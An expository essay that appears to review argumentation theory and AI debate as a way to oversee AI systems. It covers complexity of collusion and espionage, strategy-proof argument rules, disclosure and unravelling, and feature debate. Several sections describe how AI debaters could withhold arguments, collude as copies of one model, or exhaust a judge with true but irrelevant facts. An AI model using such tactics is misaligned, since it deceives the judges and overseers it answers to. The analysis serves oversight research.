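The idea comes from work on elections. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that if at least three candidates can win and no single voter dictates the result, any voting rule will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) argued that a voter might be unable to work out which false ballot to cast. They imagined a voter who knows everyone else's ballot and wants candidate *c* to win. Under many common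 rules, the voter's task is easy. The voter puts *c* first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can go there without stopping *c* from winning.

This method fails for a rule close to one that chess federations have used. Each candidate's score is the number of head-to-head contests they win minus the number they lose, and a tie goes to the candidate whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up the ballot can therefore help every rival who beat that candidate, so the voter can't settle the places one at a time. Counting the votes takes polynomial time, but Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful false ballot is NP-complete.

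Honest voters in the voting model have nothing to compute, but honest arguers must solve an NP-complete problem at each move under the grounded rule. Maher therefore calls the game resistant only if cheating is harder than playing honestly. Playing a whole game honestly under that rule is in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with the help of an NP solver. The Winning Strategy problem is PSPACE-complete, so the game is resistant to espionage.

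The comparison relies on the unproved assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, meaning that its levels are distinct. This is a stronger assumption than P differing from NP. If NP equaled coNP, for example, every level above NP would collapse into NP, and under the grounded rule the barrier to collusion would disappear even if P and NP were different. Aims that involve counting sets, such as a majority, need a similar assumption about classes built from PP.

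Governatori and colleagues also assume that, in practice, someone will punish cheats who are caught. This requires players with lasting identities and penalties large enough to deter cheating.

### Two players who want the same winner

Colluders face the Winning Sequence problem, which is to decide, given both stores, whether some sequence of legal moves ends with the chosen player winning. The chosen loser may not give up, because the rules require a player to move whenever a move exists, so the sequence must end in a position where the loser has no legal move left.

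Under the grounded rule, the collusion problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Because the players cooperate, the problem needs only one "there is" and one "for all" instead of a long alternation of them. The task is to decide whether there is a sequence of moves such that, for all sets of arguments the loser could still reveal, the set fails. Collusion is therefore computationally easier than exploiting espionage, but still harder than honest play if the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

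The result varies under other rules. The table shows where Governatori and colleagues find resistance to collusion in Pr's favour. A set of arguments rejects the claim if one of them attacks it.

| Rule | Some set accepts the claim | Every set accepts it | No set rejects it | Some set accepts it and none rejects it | Majority and other counting aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
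| Stable | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Complete | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Preferred | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Semi-stable | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ideal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Eager | no | no | yes | no | no |

(Maher's 2016 paper on the grounded and stable rules also listed "some set accepts the claim" as not resistant under the stable rule. The later chapter revises this.)

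A "no" in the table means that colluding is no harder than honest play, so a rule can get a "no" because honest play is very hard, even if collusion is hard too. Under the stable rule, when Pr needs every set to accept the claim, the Winning Sequence problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, just as it is under the grounded rule. But Pr's honest play now requires solving a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem on every turn, so colluding is no harder.

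Corruption in this sense can still lead to the right verdict. In the bridge game, suppose Op secretly wants Pr to win and volunteers the records office's confirmation along with the report of the cracked girder. Pr answers with the engineers' record and the bridge reopens, which is also the verdict of the full framework. Maher treats this as corruption because Op has betrayed a client, but it would help an overseer who wanted to know whether the bridge was safe.

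### What an auditor can check

The original model's only standard of conduct was that a player must move if able, and Op's surprisingly generous play in the bridge game met that standard. Maher therefore looked for further standards that an outside auditor could enforce. He requires that a standard never force a player to choose between obeying it and improving the chance of winning, because otherwise a player who breaks it may just be trying to win.

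Two plausible standards fail this test. A ban on attacking one's own arguments would make some players lose at once, because their only reply attacks another argument they hold. A rule that players must reveal as few arguments as possible can also forbid a winning move. Maher gives a game in which Op must defeat two of Pr's arguments and can use either one argument that attacks both or two arguments that attack one each. The rule requires the single argument, but Pr holds a reply that defeats it. The same reply defeats only one of the pair, so Op wins by revealing both.

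A rule requiring minimal moves passes, because extra arguments never improve a move. An auditor can use the public record alone to check that moves were minimal, though this check is coNP-complete under the grounded rule. To check that the loser had no move left, the auditor also needs access to the loser's private arguments.

The new standard makes collusion under the stable rule harder relative to honest play, and Maher proves that every aim he considers under that rule becomes resistant. But the standard also forbids the move Op used to volunteer the truth about the bridge, which is an odd result for an overseer.

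More standards cannot close every gap. Maher argues this from a game in which one player has two possible replies and the choice decides who wins. A variant of the two-route example shows the problem. Let *a*, *d* and *f* be known facts, and let Pr hold two ways to prove *b*:

- through *g*, with *a* ⇒ *g* and *g* ⇒ *b*;
- through *c*, with *d* ⇒ *c* and *c* ⇒ *b*.

Op holds the rule *e*, *f* ⇒ ¬*b* and needs *e* to use it. If Op's other rule is *c* ⇒ *e*, Pr wins through *g* and loses through *c*. If it is *g* ⇒ *e*, Pr wins through *c* and loses through *g*. Pr's position looks the same in both cases, so a standard that banned either route would sometimes ban the only winning move. The auditor therefore has to allow both routes and cannot tell a player who lost on purpose from one who guessed wrong.

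Governatori and colleagues conclude that collusion seems to be detectable only when every permitted way of playing leads to the same winner. They mention that the naive acceptance rule has this property for all but the counting aims. This rule allows every largest possible set of arguments that do not attack one another, but it has the property because rebuttal has no effect. If Pr needs the claim to be in every such set, one conflicting argument from Op normally defeats Pr, and nothing Pr adds can change that. Governatori and colleagues consider the rule unsuitable for strategic argument.

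### Why the deterrent is weak

All these results concern the worst case. Bartholdi and colleagues wanted a voting rule that was dependably hard to abuse, as a good cipher is hard to break, but said that complexity theory could not yet provide one. They acknowledged that effective shortcuts would make their idea less important in practice. Governatori and colleagues call for experiments to test how hard the argumentation problems are in practice.

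Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, surveyed two decades of work and reported that the evidence so far suggested that no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate. One line of proofs showed that if every ranking of the candidates is equally likely, trying random ballots works often enough to be useful, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship. Real votes are less random, so they left the question open. They also pointed out that software agents have the patience and computing power for elaborate manipulation.

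Another weakness of espionage as a test case is that PSPACE-completeness makes it hard to find a strategy that is certain to win, but a spy may be content with better odds. For example, Pr did not need a general strategy to avoid the long route after seeing Op's rules. Governatori and colleagues also leave open the case of a spy who learns only some of the opponent's arguments, which they think may be more realistic.

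### Debaters that are copies of one model

None of these theorems is about AI debaters, so applying them to AI debate is an inference. Suppose both debaters are copies of one model and receive the same information, which would be possible under the original debate proposal's suggestion of using one network for both sides. Suppose also that each can predict everything the other might argue, that the judge applies the grounded rule to whatever they reveal, and that the full framework gives the correct answer.

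Unlike Maher's spy, a debater who can predict an argument can usually make it too. The two copies can then draw on the same arguments. If they may also reveal any number of arguments per turn, the game becomes computationally easy, because the honest debater can reveal everything that remains on its first turn. The pool then contains the full framework, so the verdict is correct, the opponent has nothing to add, and withholding arguments no longer helps the wrong side. In the bridge example, Pr can cite the records office without waiting for Op to do so.

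The conclusion changes if only one copy can produce crucial evidence, such as a document the other knows about but cannot show. Each debater is then in the same position as Maher's spy. The game is finite and has no draws, so one debater has a winning strategy, but that debater may be the dishonest one, as in the bridge game. Finding the strategy is PSPACE-complete for either side, so the honest debater has no advantage.

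Requiring players to be consistent can also bring the hardness back. In the strategic argumentation game, players may attack their own earlier arguments, and without this freedom the honest debater could not always reveal everything. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, study disputes in which both sides draw on one visible graph, but neither may make arguments that conflict with its own earlier ones. In their example, two witnesses claim to have seen Miss Scarlett leave the library at the time of a crime, one by the west exit and one by the east. She can rebut either witness, but the two rebuttals contradict each other, so what she should say depends on which accusation she faces. Andrews and colleagues prove that deciding whether a position can survive one such exchange is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and that deciding whether it can survive a whole dispute is PSPACE-complete.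 Copies that know all the same arguments could therefore still be unable to work out which of them should win.

Copies of a model might also collude without exchanging a message, if both preferred the same wrong verdict and each could predict the other's play. If they shared a store of arguments and had no limits on what they could reveal, they would have to break the rule that a player must move if able to. The honest side can then correct any wrong verdict by revealing every remaining argument, so it can lose only by stopping early. To detect an early stop, an auditor would need to know which arguments neither debater mentioned. The auditor could ask a third copy for them, but that copy might withhold them for the same reason.

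## When a player gains nothing by hiding arguments

An auditor cannot catch withholding without knowing what arguments the players hold. A designer could instead look for rules under which hiding an argument never helps. Economists call this kind of work mechanism design. A set of rules is strategy-proof if each player does at least as well by being truthful as by doing anything else, whatever the other players do. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) brought this approach to argument graphs.

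In this game, all players reveal their arguments at the same time, and a judge applies the grounded rule to all of them. There are no later turns, so players can't hold an argument in reserve as they can in the turn-taking game. They can still hide arguments entirely, but an outside verifier checks whether a player could really make each revealed argument and removes anyone who fabricates one.

### A chain in which hiding pays

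A year later, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, studied players who each want the judge to accept one particular argument, which they call the player's focal argument. Their main example is a chain of four arguments, and the bridge can illustrate it:

- **A** (contractor): The bridge can reopen, because it carried its test load.
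- **B** (inspector): A girder has since cracked. This attacks A.
- **C** (engineer): Our record shows that we replaced the girder. This attacks B.
- **D** (contractor): That record concerns a different bridge. This attacks C.

The contractor's focal argument is A. If everyone reveals everything, D defeats C, so B stands and A falls. If the contractor hides D, C defeats B, so A stands and the bridge reopens. The contractor says nothing false, but wins because the engineer's mistake goes uncorrected.

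To state the exact condition, write *K*ᵢ for the arguments that player *i* holds, *f*ᵢ for that player's focal argument, *O* for whatever the others reveal, and *G*(*X*) for the arguments that the grounded rule accepts when *X* is on the table. Rahwan and colleagues prove that the game is strategy-proof exactly when, for every player *i*, every *H* ⊆ *K*ᵢ and every *O*,

*f*ᵢ ∉ *G*(*K*ᵢ ∪ *O*) implies *f*ᵢ ∉ *G*((*K*ᵢ \ *H*) ∪ *O*).

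In words, a player who loses after revealing everything must also lose after hiding any part of it. This nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness, and checking it directly means going through every possible *H* and *O*. They therefore add a sufficient condition that a designer can check on the graph. No argument in a player's own store may lead to that player's focal argument through an odd number of attacks. One attack harms the argument at the end of the path, two in a row defend it, and three harm it again. D reaches A in three attacks, so the contractor does not meet this condition.

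The condition is hard to meet because the path may run through other people's arguments. The contractor's two arguments look compatible until the inspector and the engineer present theirs. The condition is also stricter than necessary. If the contractor could show that the inspector had examined the wrong bridge, that argument alone would defeat B, and the contractor would lose nothing by revealing D.

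Rahwan and Larson earlier considered players who want the judge to accept as many of their arguments as possible, such as politicians who are embarrassed whenever an argument fails. They prove that, for these players, revealing everything is optimal if no argument in a player's store indirectly attacks another in the same store. They also present this condition as necessary, but their proof only gives one graph in which breaking it makes hiding beneficial. The four-argument chain breaks the condition too, yet hiding doesn't help there. A contractor who hides D gains A but loses D, so the number of accepted arguments stays at one. In the graph they use, the contractor would have another argument that B attacks, so hiding D would gain two arguments and lose one.

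Strategy-proofness is even harder to guarantee without the outside verifier. Rahwan and colleagues show that it can still be guaranteed by also requiring that no argument outside a player's store defends that player's focal argument, directly or indirectly. The bridge chain breaks this condition too, because C defends A. If the engineer stayed silent, the contractor would be tempted to claim knowledge of the record.

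### What the theorem would require of AI debaters

Nobody has applied these theorems to AI debate. If two debaters each submitted one set of arguments and the judge applied the grounded rule, the path condition would require that neither debater know any argument that indirectly damages its own answer. This condition will often fail, because a capable debater who has studied a contested question will usually know arguments on both sides.

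An overseer can manage without full strategy-proofness. If the inspector also knew argument D, that the record concerned a different bridge, she would present it to protect her own argument. The contractor would still have a motive to hide D, but hiding it would no longer change the verdict.

The computational burden also differs from that in the turn-taking game, because here it falls on the player who withholds arguments. A player who reveals everything has nothing to work out, but one who wants to hide the right arguments must search for a subset that gets the focal argument accepted. Even if the player knows what everyone else will reveal, this is the same NP-complete problem as finding a legal move under the grounded rule. An overseer would want the burden to fall this way, but the result covers only the worst case. In a chain of four arguments, the contractor finds the profitable omission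 at once.

Better knowledge doesn't necessarily make players more open. Governatori and colleagues report a result by Thimm and García that, in their model, a player who knows the full framework can do no better than never revealing an argument that attacks another of the player's own. Players without that knowledge cannot safely follow this policy.

The naive rule removes the incentive to hide arguments because the winner depends only on which arguments the players hold, but it also means that rebuttal has no effect. When A, B and C have all been revealed, the rule allows two sets, {A, C} and {B}. If A must belong to both sets to succeed, it fails even when C, the engineer's record, is revealed. If A needs to belong to only one, it succeeds with or without the record.

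### Reading silence as bad news

The grounded rule treats the arguments presented as the only ones that exist, but economists usually assume a judge who asks why a party kept quiet. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) analyses such a judge.

Suppose a contractor has a safety report that scores a bridge from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. The contractor wants a judge to estimate the score as high as possible, and can show the report or stay silent but cannot forge it. A judge who ignored the contractor's motives would estimate 3 after silence, so a contractor with a 1 or a 2 would hide the report.

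A sceptical judge reasons further:

1. Contractors with a 4 or a 5 would show their reports, so silence means a score of 1, 2 or 3. The average of these is 2.
2. A contractor with a 3 would rather show it than receive an estimate of 2. Silence now means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5.
3. A contractor with a 2 would rather show it as well. Silence therefore means 1.

The judge learns the score in every case, even though the contractor has no wish to be candid. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sufficiently sophisticated judge who knows what a party could reveal and what it wants may not need an opposing party. If the judge lacks this knowledge, competition between parties can make up for it, but only if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

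The argument breaks down when the judge cannot tell whether there was anything to reveal. The economists Ronald Dye and Hyun Song Shin developed models of this situation. Suppose that, out of ten typical contractors, five never obtained a report and the other five have reports with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the judge faces seven silent contractors. The five without reports would score 3 on average, so the judge's estimate for a silent contractor is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.57. A contractor with a 2 prefers that estimate to the truth, while a contractor with a 3 shows the report, so the process stops there. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025) describes this effect as the benefit of the doubt, where investors remain sceptical of a silent manager but managers with bad enough news can still hide it.

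The more likely a contractor is to have a report, the less it gains by staying silent. If only one contractor in ten lacked a report, only contractors with a 1 would hide theirs, and the judge's estimate for a silent contractor would drop to about 1.71.

A judge in an AI debate will often face the harder version of the problem. If a debater doesn't answer the point about the cracked girder, the judge doesn't know whether anyone has an engineers' record, or whether the debater looked for one. Treating every silence as a confession would punish debaters who had nothing to hide, but always giving them the benefit of the doubt would reward debaters who had something to hide.

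People also tend to be too trusting of silence, even when they know that the other party has information. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which some senders profited from this trust by withholding information. When the experimenters told participants after each round what the silent senders had known, play slowly moved towards full disclosure. An overseer could give judges similar practice on questions with known answers, but only if someone could tell them afterwards what the debaters had left out.

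### A judge with time for two arguments

Even fully informed debaters must leave out some arguments when the judge has little time. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask which procedure then produces the fewest wrong verdicts. In their model, five issues bear on a decision, and each favours one of two debaters. All 32 possible patterns are equally likely, and the judge wants to side with the debater favoured by the majority of issues. Both debaters know the whole pattern. Each argument shows that one issue favours the speaker, and the judge has time for only two arguments in total.

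| Procedure | Fewest wrong verdicts among 32 patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One debater presents two arguments | 4 | 12.5% |
| Both present one argument at the same moment | 5, on average | 15.6% |
| One presents an argument and the other replies | 3 | 9.4% |

With a single speaker, the listener can announce that the speaker wins by showing two of issues 1, 2 and 3, or both of issues 4 and 5. A speaker with three favourable issues can always do one or the other. The speaker wins wrongly only when exactly two issues are favourable and they form one of the four winning pairs.

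When one debater replies to the other, the listener can do better by deciding in advance which replies are good enough:

| First speaker's issue | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A first speaker who raises issue 1 wins if issue 2 also favours them, because the opponent then cannot use issue 2 in reply. The outcome is wrong in three of the patterns. The first speaker wrongly wins when only issues 1 and 2, or only issues 3 and 4, favour them, and wrongly loses when issues 1, 3 and 5 do.

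A short count shows that no such list of replies can do better. Group each opening issue with the replies that defeat it. The first speaker wins whenever all the issues in one of these five groups favour them. A group of two issues causes one wrong win but secures the right verdict in three of the ten patterns where the speaker has exactly three issues. A group of three secures only one. With two groups of two, the five groups secure at most nine of the ten patterns, which gives at least three errors. Three groups of two already cause three wrong wins, and using fewer than two leaves more of the ten patterns unsecured. (A group of one issue causes five wrong wins by itself.)

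Under this rule, issue 5 is a good answer to issue 2 but no answer to issue 3, although all five issues count equally towards the right decision. The choice of reply is informative because it suggests which other replies the debater lacked. In an experiment by Glazer and Rubinstein, people found an argument about Manila a more persuasive answer to one about Bangkok than an argument about a more distant city. A debater who replies with a more distant city presumably had no argument about a closer one.

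### How hard it is to find the best rule

The single-speaker problem has only ten pairs of issues, so a program can find the best list of winning pairs by trying all 1,024 lists. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) study the general problem in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*. In it, a sender knows the true situation and always wants the judge to say yes. The situation determines which pieces of evidence the sender can show, and the sender may withhold evidence but not forge it. The judge wants to be right as often as possible and commits beforehand to a list of evidence that earns a yes.

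A judge who always says yes or always says no, whichever is more often right, is correct at least half the time, and so is at least half as accurate as a judge using the best list. Hoefer and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed improvement on this factor of two. The difficulty comes from overlap in the candidates' evidence. Accepting a diploma, for example, lets in both the good and the bad candidates who have one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on which other evidence the judge accepts. Allowing the sender to say nothing doesn't make the problem easier, because a judge who accepted silence would accept everybody, and rejecting it would leave the original problem.

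Some restrictions make it easier to find a good list. If no situation offers more than two pieces of evidence, an efficient algorithm can find a list within a factor of 1.1 of the best. The judge can find the best list exactly if every deserving situation has one piece of evidence that is hardest to imitate, meaning that any undeserving sender who could show it could also show all the other evidence available in that situation.

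Once the judge has announced a list, the sender can easily respond by showing something on it if possible. The judge, or whoever designs the rules, has to do the hard computation. If the judge cannot commit to a list, Hoefer and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a stable pair of strategies, but in some stable pairs the judge does only half as well as with the best list. Their model has one sender and no opponent, so it doesn't settle how hard the design problem is for a debate. It does show that even when lying is impossible, it can be infeasible for a judge to follow the instruction "draw the right inference from what the debater chose to show".

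### Whether withholding is dishonest

Rahwan and Larson call hiding arguments "a more insidious form of lying" than making them up. Their example is a witness who conceals evidence against the defendant because it would also damage the witness's reputation. According to Governatori and colleagues, Chiaki Sakama's 2012 work on debate games includes a similar condemnation of players who hide an argument that defeats one they have put forward.

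The opponent in the earlier bridge game fits that description, but the contractor in the four-argument chain fits it less easily, because the hidden argument D defeats the engineer's statement and attacks nothing the contractor said. Yet both players get a verdict that the full framework would reverse, so a ban on Sakama's kind of dishonesty would leave the contractor free to mislead the judge.

Governatori and colleagues regard hiding as inherent to adversarial argument, and observe that honesty is the best strategy in the simultaneous game only under very restrictive conditions. Their position suits a lawyer, who serves a client, better than an overseer, who has no interest in which debater wins.

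A rule against hiding arguments is hard to enforce on either view. Rahwan and Larson consider hidden arguments almost impossible to detect in practice. Governatori and colleagues cite a more hopeful result by Parsons and Sklar, that an opponent becomes almost certain to catch a lie if the same players meet enough times. AI debaters could meet thousands of times, but repetition exposes a withheld argument only if someone else eventually finds it.

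## Feature debate: selected true facts and a judge with limited patience

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a model called feature debate, in which the true answer can lose because the judge has time for only some of the facts. This can happen even though both debaters know everything about the world, either may state any fact, and neither can lie. Hiding an argument, by contrast, usually works only if nobody else can supply it.

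Feature debate generalises the digit game of Irving and colleagues, in which players revealed genuine pixels one at a time. Kovařík and Carey wanted to know how arguments relate to the facts that make an answer true, so they thought Dung's argument graphs, in which the structure of the arguments is fixed in advance, were less relevant.

### The rules and the best play

A world *w* is a list of features *w*₁, *w*₂, …, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, *f* is always 1 or 0. The debate then runs as follows:

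1. Both debaters see the whole of *w*, and each names an answer, *a*₁ or *a*₂, at the same moment.
2. Chance decides who starts. The debaters alternate for *N* turns each, and on every turn the speaker reveals one new feature.
3. The judge, who knows how probable each possible world was beforehand, updates on the 2*N* revealed features and reaches an estimate *f̂*.
4. Debater 1 scores |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, and debater 2 scores the negative of that. The answer closer to *f̂* becomes the outcome.

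The debate error is the distance between the outcome and *f*(*w*). Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of the model because the judge can check one feature per debate, which is enough to deter lying.

Unlike the sceptical judge, who draws inferences from what the debaters leave out, this judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. Many people do the same. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found that a substantial fraction of experimental participants considered only the information in front of them, and that for many of them the missing information did not even come to mind.

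The debater with the higher answer wants to push *f̂* up, and the other wants to push it down. If both play perfectly, the final estimate depends only on who starts:

*L* = max min … max min *f̂*, when the debater pushing up starts;

*U* = min max … min max *f̂*, when the debater pushing down starts.

Each of the 2*N* "max" and "min" steps is a choice of one feature to reveal. The second speaker can always respond to the first, so *L* is never greater than *U*. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those from *L* to *U*. Any answer outside that range, including the true answer *f*(*w*) if it falls there, loses on average to any answer inside it. The worst debate error under optimal play is therefore the larger of |*L* − *f*(*w*)| and |*U* − *f*(*w*)|.

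### Enough turns, and one too few

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, optimal play always leads to the truth. Each debater has *N* turns, so either can reveal every relevant feature alone. The estimate then equals *f*(*w*), and further reveals cannot change it. The debater pushing up can therefore guarantee an estimate of at least *f*(*w*), and the debater pushing down can guarantee one of at most *f*(*w*). Hence *L* = *U* = *f*(*w*), and the only optimal answer is the true one.

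One more relevant feature can ruin this. Suppose that a bridge is safe only if all four of its girders are sound, that all four are sound, and that each debater has three turns. The contractor, who says that the bridge is safe, can show the judge only three sound girders. The inspector, who says that it is unsafe, uses his turns to describe the paint, which is irrelevant. If the judge gives each girder an independent probability *p* of being sound, the judge's final estimate that the bridge is safe is *p*, while the true answer is 1. With *p* = 1/2, the judge is left undecided, and with *p* = 1/100, the judge wrongly concludes with 99% confidence that the bridge is unsafe.

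Kovařík and Carey construct an example where the error is exactly 1, the largest possible. Each feature can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and counts as satisfied only if it equals 1. The judge assigns this probability zero, so the judge's estimate stays at 0 until the debaters have revealed every relevant feature.

The question puts the contractor at a disadvantage, because he must prove every part of his claim while the inspector only has to avoid helping him. But the judge's error reaches 1/2 only in the worst case, when all four girders are sound. With *p* = 1/2, that is one pattern of girders in sixteen. In the other fifteen, the inspector can show a bad girder and the judge gets the answer right, so the average error is 1/16 × 1/2, or about 3%. Judges with accurate expectations will seldom be badly wrong about such questions, but a judge who is far too pessimistic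 about girders could be wrong about most safe bridges.

### A question that stays open to the end

The answer to an exclusive-or question is yes when an odd number of features equal 1. For example, a lamp could be wired to four switches so that it is lit when an odd number of them are up. Flipping any one switch then turns the lamp on or off. The judge can't see the lamp and thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down.

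Suppose again that each debater has three turns. The positions of three switches give no information about the lamp, because the fourth could still turn it on or off. A debater who answers 1/2 can refuse to reveal any switch, and the other has too few turns to reveal all four. The only optimal answer is therefore 1/2, although the truth is always 0 or 1. The debate error is 1/2 in every world, so the average error equals the worst-case error, unlike in the girder example.

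It is unclear whether this counts as a failure of debate. The judge started and ended at 1/2, so the judge learned nothing from the debate but was not misled by it. Debate error measures only how far the outcome is from the truth, and does not account for how much the judge knew at the start.

A small change to the example makes the judge alternate between confidence that the lamp is lit and confidence that it is off. Suppose there are ten switches, all of them up, but the judge thinks each has only a 1/100 chance of being up. Before the debate, the judge gives the lamp a 9% chance of being lit. When a debater reveals one raised switch, the judge still expects the others to be down, so the estimate jumps to 92%. A second raised switch lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%. If each debater has three turns, the last speaker decides the verdict, because they can always reveal another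 switch, or mention an irrelevant fact if the estimate already suits them.

If the judge's expectations are right, ten raised switches are extremely unlikely. The example matters more when the judge's expectations are wrong, because the judge can then swing back and forth in ordinary worlds.

### True facts that use up the other side's turns

A debater can also gain a time advantage by raising a problem that takes longer to answer than to state. Suppose the bridge has three girders and each debater has five turns, so the contractor can easily show that all three are sound. Now suppose there may also be a defect report, which makes the bridge unsafe unless three repair certificates exist. The judge considers both reports and certificates very unlikely.

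At first this possibility hardly affects the estimate, because the judge doesn't expect a report. When the inspector reveals one, the estimate drops almost to 0. The contractor holds all three certificates, but showing them takes three of his five turns, and he needs three more for the girders, so he has to leave something out. If the inspector has two such reports, revealing them takes two turns, but the contractor needs six for the certificates alone, so he cannot lift the estimate far above 0.

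Everything the inspector revealed was true, but a judge who saw all the features would have declared the bridge safe. Kovařík and Carey compare this to stalling until the judge runs out of patience and settles for a surface impression.

Irrelevant facts don't affect the judge in the model, but they can mislead real judges. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports an experiment in which AI judges could ask an oracle to check some of the debaters' statements. This raised the judges' failure rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. In some of the failed debates, the judge had asked the oracle to check a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and the oracle had confirmed it.

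### Why better debaters would not help

In all these examples, the errors come from the judge's limits. The debaters already know every feature and can compute the best play, so making them more capable would change nothing.

Patience is only one of these. The sceptical judge of Milgrom and Roberts would notice that the inspector had three turns and never showed a bad girder, and infer that there was none. The four-switch lamp also becomes easy if the judge may order each debater to reveal two particular switches or lose. Six turns are more than enough for four switches, but the ordinary rules let the debaters waste them. Even this judge would fail on a lamp with more than 2*N* switches, because the debaters would have too few turns to reveal them all.

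### Independent pros and cons

Debate works better when each fact adds its own weight to one side, whatever the other facts are. Suppose that the question is how likely a "yes" is, given all the features, and that the features are independent of one another once we know whether the answer is yes or no. The weight of a feature is then

log [P(feature | yes) / P(feature | no)].

A weight of 2, using natural logarithms, means the fact is about 7.4 times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. The judge's log-odds, log [P(yes) / P(no)], are the starting log-odds plus the weights of all the revealed facts. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that the answer is yes.

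In this example, the judge starts at 0, a probability of one half. The facts for "yes" have weights 2, 1 and 1, and the facts against it have weights 1.5 and 0.5. Together they give 4 − 2 = 2, so the true answer is a probability of 0.88. Each debater does best by revealing the strongest remaining fact on their own side.

| Rounds | Judge's log-odds | Probability | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
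| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.88 | 0 |

In the third round, the debater arguing against "yes" has no facts left and must say something irrelevant. The order of speaking makes no difference because the weights add up, so *L* = *U*.

The judge can also tell how far off the estimate might be. Since the debaters lead with their strongest facts, any fact still hidden after two rounds has a weight of at most 1. A judge who knows that only five features matter can infer that one remains and that the true log-odds lie between 0 and 2. The judge can therefore stop then, knowing that "yes" is at least as likely as "no".

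Even when the facts are independent, a judge who stops early can reach the wrong answer if the case for the right one rests on many weak facts. Suppose one fact of weight 2 supports "yes" and ten facts of weight 0.5 oppose it. The true log-odds are −3, a probability of about 0.05. After one round, the judge's log-odds are 1.5, a probability of 0.82. The judge still leans towards "yes" after three rounds, and leans towards "no" only from the fifth.

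Kovařík and Carey find a second favourable case, in which the judge can absorb only one binary digit of a feature at a time but later features matter less and less. Suppose changing feature *i* can move the answer by at most *K*/2ⁱ, for some constant *K*. Either debater can then ensure that the error is at most *K*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ after *n*(*n* + 1)/2 rounds by working through the digits in a sensible order. With *K* = 1, the bound is about 0.11 after 15 rounds and 0.006 after 55.

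### When the last word decides

With the ten switches, the last speaker could get either verdict. Kovařík and Carey show that if both debaters give optimal answers, whoever argues second scores |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, the distance between those answers. Choosing the order at random makes this fair to the debaters but does not make the verdict more accurate. Whatever the truth is, one end of the range from *L* to *U* is at least half the range's width away from it, so optimal play can end in a large error when the range is wide.

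An overseer can check for this without knowing the right answer by running the debate again with the order reversed. If the verdict changes, something is wrong, but an unchanged verdict doesn't show that it is correct. In the four-girder example, the estimate is the same whichever debater starts, and the error can still be as large as possible.

Moving last is a clear advantage in the digit game. In one version of the four-pixel game, the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrongly. The honest player won 51.0% of these debates when moving first and 68.4% when the liar moved first. When the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player's win rates rose to 83.8% and 86.7%, so the gap shrank from 17.4 percentage points to 2.9.

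Debates in ordinary language also show order effects, though not always in the same direction. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI models debate subjective questions before an AI judge. In all but one pairing, the second debater won significantly more than half of the 290 debates. Carro and colleagues therefore had the debaters speak simultaneously in their later study. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference was larger, 75% against 32%, in the debates where they had rewritten neither side's speeches.

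In feature debate, the second speaker never does worse than the first, so there can be no first-mover advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest that real debates might have one because of anchoring and framing, where early statements affect how people interpret later ones. A first-mover advantage is therefore a sign of a problem with the judge rather than with the length of the debate.

### Letting debaters make larger claims

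The most artificial rule in feature debate is that debaters can only state single features. In an example from Irving and colleagues, debaters can also make broader claims about a photograph of a cat. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The opponent, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each answer commits the opponent to something more specific, until the dispute is about a single pixel that the judge can look at.

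Such commitments would remove the failures above. If the inspector must say which girder is unsound, the contractor needs one turn to show that it is fine. If he must say which repair certificate is missing, the contractor shows that one. In the lamp example, one debater can state whether the number of raised switches is odd or even in each half of the row. An opponent who disputes the total must dispute one of the halves, and the debaters then divide that half in the same way. A row of 1,024 switches takes ten such steps, and then the judge looks at a single switch.

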